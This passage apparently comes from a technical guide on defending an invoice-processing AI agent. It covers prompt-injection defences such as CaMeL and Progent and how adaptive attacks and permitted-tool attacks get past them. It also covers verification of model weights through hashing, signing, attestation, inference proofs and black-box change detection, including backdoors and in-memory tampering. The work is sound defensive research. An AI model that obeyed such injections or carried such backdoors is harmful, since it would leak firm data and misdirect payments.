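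Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea further in 2025 with CaMeL, which controls the agent's whole plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts, which would handle an invoice like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but never the invoice. It writes a short program: open the invoice, get the amount and order number, look up the order, then email the finance team if they match and the supplier if they don't.
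2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, passes the invoice to a second model that has no tools. This model returns the amount and the order number.
3. The interpreter labels both values with their source, and the labels carry over to anything computed from them.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's rules. One rule might be that nothing taken from the finance director's mailbox may go to an outside address.

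The hidden line reaches only the second model, which cannot send email and can at worst return false values. An attacker may therefore influence which of the two planned emails goes out and what figures it contains, but cannot add a third email.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that their agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within the limits the developers set for the attacker, but they also showed that data can leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error.

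Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an injection can pass from one agent to another even when CaMeL protects both. Suppose the invoice agent summarises an invoice and sends the summary to a payment agent. The payment agent treats whatever it receives as its user's request, so its planning model reads any injected text in the summary as an instruction. The remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels and have the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool output.

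They tested five models on AgentDojo tasks divided among teams of agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% when it protected each agent separately, and in none with the separate channels. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so these results show little about how much CaMeL would help a strong model against a determined attacker. The loss of usefulness was clearer, since protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate on a separate set of professional tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

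### Checking each call against a policy

Progent lets the agent plan as it likes and checks each tool call just before it runs. Firms can add it to an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires them to rebuild the agent around a new interpreter. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments. The invoice agent's policy might include:

`allow send_email when recipient in [finance team, supplier addresses on file]`

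Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It would therefore block the call to send the stolen emails, because the thief's address is not on file.

Nobody could write a separate policy for every request an employee might make, so a language model drafts one from the request and revises it as the agent learns more. The revisions are the risky part, since the model bases them on tool outputs that an attacker may have written. Shi, He and colleagues deal with this by comparing the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of all tool calls that policy P allows, a revised policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

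A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

in other words when it allows nothing that the old policy did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, does the comparison. Any other revision needs approval, from a person or from rules the firm has set. In tests on AgentDojo, 6% of revisions did.

With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every expansion of the policy automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded.

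### A blocked call as an alarm

When Progent blocks the email to the thief, it also alerts the firm that something has gone wrong. The firm learns more from this refusal than from a text detector's alarm, because the agent tried to carry out the instruction and didn't merely read it. The response is also less urgent, because the email has already been blocked. If the refusal comes on a Friday evening and the engineer doesn't see it until Monday, the invoice is late but the thief hasn't received the firm's emails.

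The alarm doesn't depend on what caused the behaviour. *Agenra* (2026), a more recent system of the same type, aims to block forbidden calls even if the agent makes them deliberately. If a backdoor in the weights made the agent send mail to an outsider, that would break the same rule as if an injected instruction had caused it. The engineer couldn't tell from the refusal which was responsible, and would still have to replay the invoice on a trusted copy of the model.

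However, a blocked call works as an alarm only if someone is told about it. In its developers' tests, Progent answered a blocked call with an error message encouraging the agent to try something else, so the agent could finish its task without anyone learning of the attempt. A firm can instead have Progent stop the agent or notify the user. Some blocked calls will be false alarms because the policy is too narrow for a legitimate task. OWASP recommends watching for a high rate of blocked calls from one agent or session. This should help distinguish an attack from an occasional mistake, although a careful attacker may need only one attempt.

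However, a log with no alarms proves little. *Agenra* points out that a monitor cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy, and that a call raises no alarm if it breaks no rule.

### When a model writes the policy

If a model drafts the policy, an attacker can try to mislead that model as well as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a tool result containing an injection may cause Progent to loosen its own restrictions. The solver keeps this from going unnoticed, but whoever approves the looser restrictions can still make a mistake.

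In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested how much this matters. They used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies, and allowed policies to expand. They combined the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with all of that setting's injected tasks. They ran the agent without a defence, then with Progent against the benchmark's standard attack, and then with Progent against an attack aimed at the model that updates the policy. They repeated the study three times.

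| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average success of attacks | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average share of user tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent stayed effective against the adaptive attack, but that attack was probably weak. It did worse than the standard attack on average, and the researchers suspect that the changes meant to mislead the policy model also made the injection less persuasive to the agent. The workspace results can't be used to compare the defences, because the agent ignored every injection there even without protection. The researchers also didn't test attacks that use only permitted tools, or attacks optimised with access to the model's weights.

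With Progent, the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task and completed far fewer tasks. The drop in completed tasks came entirely from the Slack and workspace settings. In banking, the closest of the three settings to invoice processing, the agent completed 31.9% of its tasks under the standard attack, with or without Progent.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker whose only feedback was whether each attempt succeeded. Five of the defences had almost completely stopped fixed attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The automated attacker succeeded against four of those five, all except Progent.

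### What rules cost and what they miss

Rules work best when the firm knows in advance what the agent will need to do. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, with an average of 33 tools to choose from instead of AgentDojo's 20. The documents in these tasks also contain legitimate instructions, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it depends heavily on the initial plan, and Progent lost much of its usefulness because accurate policies are hard to write for so many tools. These problems should affect an invoice agent, which repeats the same few steps, much less than a general office assistant.

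For the accounts department, the more serious objection is that an attacker may need only the tools that the rules allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that where outgoing mail is permitted, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible email. In a payment example from *ToolFence* (2026), a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and a message from elsewhere tells it to use a different account. The agent calls the expected payment tool, so checking the tool's name doesn't reveal the attack. The software has to check whether the account number came from the bill, which it can do using CaMeL's labels.

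Even that fails if the thief has got into the supplier's mailbox and changed the bank details on the invoice itself, because the account number then comes from the document it should come from. It would help to let the agent pay only accounts already in the firm's supplier records, but somebody has to update those records when a real supplier changes banks. Progent excludes from its scope attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and attacks that affect only what the agent writes. An injection could still put a false reason for approval into a permitted email to the finance team.

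The Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026) recommends least privilege and human approval. Least privilege means giving an AI tool access only to the data and systems it needs, backed by an inventory of what it can reach. An invoice agent doesn't need to read the finance director's mail, and without that access the theft in the first example would have failed at the second tool call. The recommended approval comes before an AI tool runs code or makes a high-impact change, such as erasing data. Changing a supplier's bank details should also require approval.

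If a clerk had to approve all 10,000 invoices, the agent would save the firm little. Narisetty and colleagues also warn that people who face too many requests stop reading them carefully. Changes of bank details are rare enough for someone to check each one properly. The clerk should ring the supplier on a number already in the firm's records, because the thief may have changed the number on the invoice too.

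## Checking the model file and the machine that runs it

A firm that runs its own model can check directly whether anyone has altered it, because the weights are a file and security teams already know how to verify that a file is the one they approved. Rules on tool calls can stop an altered model from emailing data to an attacker, but they can't detect the alteration.

Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), argues in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that a firm should prove its weights are the same ones the publisher released, because nobody can tell from looking at weights whether a model is malicious. *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), guidance from the industry coalition CoSAI, adds that tampering with a few weights might have little noticeable effect. A file check would catch such a change, which a test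 of the model's answers could easily miss.

### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. A toy version starts at zero and takes the weights in order. For each one, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the weight and keeps the remainder after division by 997. For a model with the four weights 12, 7, 30 and 5, the total goes

12 → 379 → 812 → 252,

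so the digest is 252. If someone changes the 30 to 31, the digest becomes 283, and a firm that wrote down 252 knows that the file has changed.

An attacker can easily change the weights without changing this toy function's output. Raising the third weight by 1 and lowering the fourth by 31 gives the weights 12, 7, 31 and −26, which produce 252 again. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 mixes its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same digest. SHA-256 digests have 256 bits, so finding such a file by guessing would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

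For practical purposes, a hash check detects every change to the file. An unchanged file always gives the same digest, so the check has no false positives in the usual sense. The low base rate that makes other detectors unreliable therefore doesn't matter here, and the firm can check as often as it likes. But an authorised update also changes the digest, and a model that already contained a backdoor when its publisher computed the digest will pass every check.

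### Signatures and provenance records

A digest is useful only if the attacker can't replace it along with the file. If the firm gets both from the same compromised web page, the attacker's digest will match the attacker's file. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't sign a different digest.

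OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) applies this to models, which usually consist of many files. The software hashes each file and lists the paths and digests in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that covers the whole manifest. An altered settings file therefore fails the check, just as altered weights do. Publishers can use ordinary keys or certificates, but OpenSSF recommends Sigstore, a signing service that doesn't require them to guard a long-lived key.

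The project released version 1.0 in April 2025 and version 1.1 around October. In July 2026, Maruseac said version 1.2 would follow soon. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a site for sharing models, has worked with OpenSSF to sign models when users upload them and verify them on its own servers. Maruseac described checks built into PyTorch and other loading software only as a possibility, so for now a firm should expect to add the check itself.

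A provenance record is a signed statement about where a model came from, such as the data it was trained on or the earlier model it derives from. After an incident, firms can use these records to find the affected models. Maruseac's example is a data set that has to be withdrawn. OpenSSF's GUAC software would list every model that needs retraining, and the same search could find every model built on a poisoned one. Each statement currently needs its own file, so a model with a long history could end up with dozens. Version 2 of OMS is meant to combine them, but its designers haven't settled on a format. One proposal puts each signature on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line.

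Governments recommend much the same measures. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025, updated March 2026) and agencies including the American NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hashes, signatures and a registry of the model versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. It also recommends validating models "at the point of retrieval" and monitoring their performance continuously after that. Validation at retrieval is necessary but leaves a large gap.

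### When the check runs

The encryption used for a download protects the model file only until the download finishes, as Sharif notes in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force. After that, anyone who can write to the firm's storage can alter the file.

Suppose the invoice agent uses a 140-gigabyte model, which the firm downloads and verifies on 1 March. On 10 April, an employee edits the file. The edit has no effect at first, because the server is still using the copy it loaded into GPU memory weeks earlier. At 02:00 on 14 April, the server restarts and loads the altered file.

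If the software checks the file at every load, it computes the digest, finds a mismatch and does not start. Computing the digest takes 70 seconds at an assumed 2 gigabytes a second. The time to detect is close to zero, counted from when the altered weights would have gone into use, and the altered model never processes an invoice. An engineer may not look at the error until the morning, but the only harm by then is a delay. Confirmation is quick because the mismatch proves that the file is different.

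If the firm checked the file only on 1 March, no check will reveal the edit. Time to detect then has no upper limit, and the altered model stays in use until someone replaces it or notices the problem in another way. With a daily check, the altered model could run for up to 24 hours before the alarm, and then until an engineer responds.

A single check can be enough if nobody can write to the storage afterwards. Maruseac describes users who verify a model after download, move it to immutable storage and then trust that storage. Everyone else needs to check the model at load, and the check has to cover the same bytes the server loads, or an attacker could swap the file in between. Anyone who can edit the model shouldn't also be able to edit the approved digest or the checking script. Insiders are a realistic threat. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering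 with a saved model.

### Adapters and converted files

A LoRA adapter usually comes as a separate file, which the server combines with the main model. Anyone who can add or replace an adapter can change the agent's behaviour without changing the digest of the main file. To prevent this, the firm can sign adapters too and have the server refuse any it hasn't approved. OMS needs little change to cover adapters, because it treats a model as a collection of files in a folder.

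Converting a model causes the opposite problem, because the digest changes even when nothing is wrong. If the firm quantises its model from 16 bits to 8, almost every byte in the file changes and the publisher's signature no longer matches. The firm then has to sign the new file itself, which gives whoever runs the conversion a chance to make another change unnoticed. Version 2 of OMS should allow a signed statement that one model is a quantised version of another, but a dishonest employee could sign a false one. It would be safer for a second employee to repeat the conversion on a different machine, starting from the publisher's signed original, and compare digests. This works only if the conversion software produces exactly the same output every time. The Australian guidance recommends a similar procedure, which it calls a reproducible build.

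### Changes made in memory

Once the server has loaded the weights, it works from the copy in GPU memory and doesn't need to read the file again until it restarts. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) tested an attack on that copy. They work for Stealthium, which sells a tool for detecting such attacks. In their lab, they served a small model from a file on disk and let a malicious software library alter some of its weights in GPU memory. The model's answer to the same question then had a fundamentally different meaning. The file itself had not changed, so a hash check at load would have passed.

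Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that ordinary security tools miss the attack because they look for unusual files, programs and network connections, and the edit needs none of these. Their sensor traces each operation on the GPU back to the code that requested it. They describe detecting the weight change itself as ongoing research. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack is possible, but a test on a toy model can't show how many false alarms the sensor would raise on a busy server.

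The attacker first had to get a malicious library into the server's software, so the firm should check its libraries as strictly as its weights. The firm could also periodically read the weights back from GPU memory and hash them, which would reveal a lasting edit unless the malicious library also interfered with the reading.

Hardware attacks can also change memory. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes an attack that flips bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. Flipping one bit in a weight's exponent could drastically reduce a model's accuracy. In a common 16-bit number format, for example, flipping the top exponent bit turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655. Users would probably notice such damage in the agent's answers, but the cause would not be obvious.

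### Remote attestation

A firm that pays a host to run its model can't hash the file on the host's machine. With remote attestation, the host's hardware does it and sends the firm a signed report:

1. The firm sends the machine a random number.
2. A protected part of the hardware hashes the software that starts on the machine, and that software hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. The hardware signs the digests and the random number with a key that its manufacturer controls.
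4. The firm checks the signature and compares the digests with those it has approved. The random number shows that the host hasn't sent an old report.

The firm sends its invoices only after that, encrypted so that no other machine can read them. Anthropic has described a similar arrangement, developed with Pattern Labs, in which only servers shown to be trustworthy can read the data. It is partly meant to protect the model's weights from theft.

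Attestation takes far less computation than the cryptographic proofs described below, because the model runs much as it normally would. But the firm has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, that includes trusting the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The method also requires particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the protection on NVIDIA's H100 does not cover physical attacks. This gap matters because a dishonest host has physical access to the machine.

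Like the check at load, attestation may miss a later edit in memory, because its report covers what the machine started with. If the malicious library was there from the start and the measurement included libraries, its digest would not match the approved software.

### Replaying an answer

Another way to check a host is to examine the answers it returns. Song notes that if the host signs each answer with the name of the model that produced it, the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

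In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host records a compact fingerprint of the model's activations while the model generates an answer. A customer with a copy of the weights runs the same text through that copy and compares the fingerprints. TOPLOC uses a locality-sensitive hash, which gives similar fingerprints for similar activations. SHA-256 would not work because machines round numbers slightly differently, and even a tiny difference would change the whole digest. In the researchers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. The fingerprints take up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token answer.

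To check the fingerprint, the customer needs the weights, the full prompt and a machine powerful enough to run the model. The method suits a firm that rents an open-weight model and keeps a reference copy, but not a customer of a closed API. *DiFR* (2025) compares the output tokens instead of a fingerprint, so the host doesn't have to do any special work.

### Checking the work without repeating it

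Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying an input x by a matrix of weights W to get an output y. Someone with the genuine weights picks a secret random vector r and computes s = rᵀW once. Whenever the host returns a result y, the customer tests whether

r · y = s · x.

For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and let x be (4, 5). The correct output is (13, 15). If r is (3, 7), then s is (6, 24), and both sides of the equation equal 144. If the host's copy of W has a 2 in place of the 3, the host returns (13, 10), the left side drops to 109, and the test fails. With a matrix of 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the host does 25 million multiplications and the customer only 10,000.

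*Maverick* (2026) uses precomputed projections to let a customer check a server's multiplications as the answer arrives. Llama 4's weights take up about 400 gigabytes, but the customer stores only 3.3 gigabytes. The host has to run the protocol, but does no work beyond inference, the computation that produces an answer.

Cryptographic proofs of inference require even less from the customer. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights much as a digest does. It then sends a proof with each answer, showing that weights matching the commitment produce that answer from that prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights, so the method could work for closed models.

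For years these proofs were too slow to be practical. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took up to fifteen minutes per inference for models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights). Pal, Zahran and colleagues still considered such proofs infeasible for large models in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on the 400-billion-parameter version of Llama 4. Sable, from the same month, proves answers from models of about 30 billion parameters on a single GPU.

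| System | What the customer needs | Extra work for the host | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The weights and hardware to run them | Recording fingerprints | Less than the original inference |
| Maverick (Llama 4) | 3.3 GB of stored data | None beyond inference | Checked during the answer |
| Sable (Qwen2.5-32B) | The commitment and a 135 MiB proof | 41 to 50 times the inference | 19 seconds on one processor core |
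| FlashProve (Llama 4) | The commitment and a 19 MB proof | About 71 to 93 times the inference | About 21 seconds |

The last two overheads have different baselines, so they can't be compared to tell which system is faster. Other schemes add much less overhead. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report less than 1% extra time for the host on LLaMA2, and judge their scheme partly by how well it withstands attacks designed against it.

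### What a proof covers

FlashProve's default proof covers only one token and took 58.8 seconds on an H100 after a 1,024-token prompt. An optional setting checks a whole reply against a looser standard. Solberg points out that even then, a reply that someone has cut short passes as a shorter reply. If the agent wrote "Pay this invoice once the new bank details have been confirmed", a version ending after "Pay this invoice" could pass. Sable covers every token and the rule for when to stop.

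Both systems prove calculations on whole numbers, while production models normally use floating-point numbers. The host therefore has to serve a whole-number version of the model, or the proof will cover a different model from the one in use. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and it scored 81.8% on MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, and the firm handles more invoices than that in two months.

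Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the provider's normal service unchanged and checks random parts of the computation afterwards. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a category, or replace just under half of the tokens, without breaching the guarantee. Song designed it to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output, though a small change is all a thief needs to replace the account number in an email.

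A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a provider could commit to weights that do almost no real work and still produce valid proofs. With an open-weight model, the customer can avoid this by computing Sable's commitment from the public file. With a closed model, an unchanged commitment shows only that the weights are the same as before, but that is what a firm worried about hidden changes wants to know.

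Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Proving all 10,000 invoices would cost $640 a month if each needed a request of that size, and proving a random hundred would cost $6.40. If an attacker has altered the weights without the host's knowledge, even one proof should reveal the change, because the altered weights won't match the commitment.

A dishonest host is harder to catch. It could answer with altered weights and keep the originals for making proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that a proof made by replaying a request is not evidence of what the live service ran. The proof would fail only where the two sets of weights give different answers. If their answers differed on 5% of invoices, proofs for 100 random invoices would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of including at least one failure. But a backdoor triggered by a single supplier might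 affect one invoice in 10,000, and a sample of the same size would catch it only about 1% of the time. The firm would do better to request proofs for the invoices where a wrong answer would cost the most, such as those with new bank details.

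## Testing a model's answers for signs of change

A customer of a closed API has no file to hash, and gets a proof or an attestation report only if the provider agrees to produce one. But the customer can still send prompts and read the replies. Several research groups argue that this is enough to detect most changes, because training rarely affects only one kind of answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their test could tell its Wikipedia text from the original model's more than half the time. A customer therefore doesn't need to guess what has changed before choosing test prompts. The argument is weaker for a backdoor, which an attacker designs to leave ordinary answers unchanged.

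### Variation in an unchanged model

Any test has to allow for the variation in an unchanged model's replies, part of which is deliberate. The model gives each candidate token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should get the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that in practice it often doesn't. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the lab attributes this mainly to changes in server load. A busy server processes more requests together, which can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, and because of rounding, the order can affect the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits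 and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from the left gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

The choice of software has a larger effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) kept the weights, settings and hardware constant and changed only the program that ran the model. One small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular alternative. A customer who saw that drop might well suspect they had been given a cheaper model, although the weights were identical.

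Servers can be set up to give the same reply to the same prompt every time, but this makes them slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. A firm might accept that slowdown for its own reference copy, but it can't make a provider accept it. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services at a temperature of 0, no reply exactly matched the one from their local copy.

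The firm therefore needs a statistical test, which estimates the probability, called the p-value, that an unchanged model would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The firm raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 5%.

### Re-running a benchmark

The most familiar approach is to give the model the same test every week and compare the scores. This works for large changes but is unreliable for quantisation, which can even raise the score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Cai and colleagues measured 29.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 33.2% for its 8-bit version. A provider that doesn't disclose its temperature setting can also attribute a lower score to that setting.

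Gao and colleagues add that benchmarks usually ask for short answers and use only the model's most likely one. Two models can give the same short answers and still write different emails. Cost is also a problem. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Comparing whole replies

Gao and colleagues compare the text itself. They send 25 prompts, collect an average of ten replies to each from the API and from a reference, and count the positions at which two replies have the same token. The reference can be a trusted copy of the weights or the same API at an earlier date. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

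(average matches within the reference) + (average matches within the API) − 2 × (average matches between them).

Suppose two 50-token replies from the reference model match at 30 positions on average, and so do two from the API, but a reply from the reference model and one from the API match at only 26. The statistic is 30 + 30 − 2 × 26 = 8. For identical models, it would be close to zero.

The test cost less than a dollar per run and, at a false-positive rate of 5%, had a median true-positive rate of 77.4% against quantised models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The researchers then tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model.

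Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. On smaller models, it detected 8-bit quantisation less than 20% of the time. On a larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the 8-bit version, so a provider that uses a cheaper model for some requests would probably pass.

### Tracking log probabilities

A written reply discards most of what the model computed, because it shows which token the software picked and not how close the others came. Chauvin and colleagues use the log probabilities instead. Their procedure has five steps:

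1. Send the prompt "x" N times before the suspected change and N times after it, asking for one token each time. The API also returns log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. If a token is missing from one of these lists, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability over the earlier samples (āᵢ) and over the later ones (b̄ᵢ).
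4. Take the mean absolute difference over all n tokens: S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.
5. Shuffle the 2N samples, divide them into two new groups of N and recompute S. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

With this shuffling, known as a permutation test, testers don't need to know in advance how noisy the API is. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so shuffling them should make little difference.

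Here is a small invented example with two tokens and three samples on each side.

| Token | Before | Average | After | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48 | −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −2.00, −1.97, −2.03 | −2.00 | −1.80, −1.77, −1.83 | −1.80 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. There are 20 ways to divide six samples into two labelled groups of three. The real division and the same division with its labels swapped both give 0.15, and none of the other 18 gives more than 0.09. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 10%, which is too high to raise an alarm even though the two sets of values don't overlap. With three samples a side, the p-value can never be lower than this. With ten a side there are 184,756 divisions, and the same separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

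In this example, the probability of "Hello" fell from 61% to 55%. The firm would need more than a thousand replies from before the change and as many from after it to detect this reliably from the text alone. The method costs much less because it needs far fewer replies.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on 290 altered variants of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They made the variants by ordinary fine-tuning, by LoRA fine-tuning, by deleting some of the weights and by adding random noise to the weights. They compared the method with the test from Gao and colleagues and with 100 algebra questions from MMLU. The yearly costs are based on the firm sending every prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

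| Method | AUROC | Tokens sent per test | Tokens received per test | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 28 | 20 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 210,000 | 9,900 | $332 |
| Comparing whole replies | 0.670 | 29,000 | 20,000 | $146 |

The first two methods certainly differ in cost, but the difference in their accuracy is less certain than the table suggests, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap widely. The algebra questions probably worked well because the researchers compared scores question by question, so gains on one question couldn't cancel losses on another.

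Log-probability tracking was also far more sensitive to small changes. It detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, and it reached an AUROC of 0.9 when the researchers had deleted about one weight in a thousand. The algebra questions reached that score only when one weight in 16 was deleted, and the comparison of whole replies only when half the weights were.

All three methods struggled to detect LoRA fine-tuning, because it changes the weights so little. But Chauvin and colleagues trained their adapters very lightly, and an adapter meant to change a model's behaviour would probably be easier to detect. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on 500 examples with a learning rate 100 times higher, and could detect the change from text alone within the first pass through the examples. Neither group tested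 a backdoor.

### Four months of hourly checks

In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, which affected 29 of the 189 endpoints and seven of the ten providers. Of these changes, 34 were in open-weight models. Published weights don't change, but a host can serve an altered version or change the software around them.

Open-weight models also made up most of the sample. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models, then closed models had three changes in 11.3 endpoint-years of observation, or 0.27 per endpoint per year. The other endpoints had 34 changes in about 31.5 endpoint-years, or 1.08 per endpoint per year, four times the rate. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

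Nobody knows how many of the 37 apparent changes were real, because no provider confirmed any of them. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new software. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the host split text into tokens, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

The alarm rule was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. Besides the 12-standard-deviation condition, it required S to exceed 1.0, so a typical token's probability had to change by a factor of about 2.7. The change in the invented example, with an S of 0.15, would not have triggered the alarm, and a single fine-tuning step might not have either. A firm that wants the laboratory's sensitivity has to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

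The threshold of 1.0 also determines how long detection takes. After a change, the gap between the two 24-hour windows grows steadily, so a change that would move S by D in a full comparison sets off the alarm after roughly 24/D hours. A shift of 4 takes about six hours to detect, a shift of 2 about twelve, and a shift just above 1 about 24.

After 24 hours the gap starts to shrink, because samples from the altered model begin to enter the older window too. After 48 hours both windows contain only those samples, and the gap is back to zero. A change that hasn't raised an alarm within a day never will. A host could also introduce a change gradually. If a shift of 2 is spread evenly over ten days, neighbouring days never differ by more than 0.2.

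The firm can avoid this by also comparing each day's samples with a fixed set from the day it approved the model. It would then get more alarms from harmless software updates, and would have to collect a new fixed set each time it explained such an alarm.

### Border inputs

Most endpoints on OpenRouter don't return log probabilities, so a customer can't use log-probability tracking on them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by several of the researchers who developed that technique, describes B3IT, a method that uses only the returned text.

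The method relies on border inputs, prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If their scores differ by g, one token is exp(g/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T. When g is zero, they are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose a small change in the weights makes g equal to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, one token becomes 1.01 times as likely as the other, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the model gives practically the same answer every time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes smaller changes detectable. But if a prompt has one clear favourite, a low temperature hides small changes, because the reply stays the same.

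Exact ties ought to be extremely rare, but limited precision rounds nearby scores to the same value, and the random variation described above pushes near-ties one way or the other. The noise that gets in the way of other tests helps here. A firm would use the method like this:

1. It sends very short random prompts three times each at a temperature of 0, and keeps five that get more than one answer.
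2. It sends each of the five 50 times to record how often each answer occurs.
3. At every check it sends each of them three times and compares the answers with the record.

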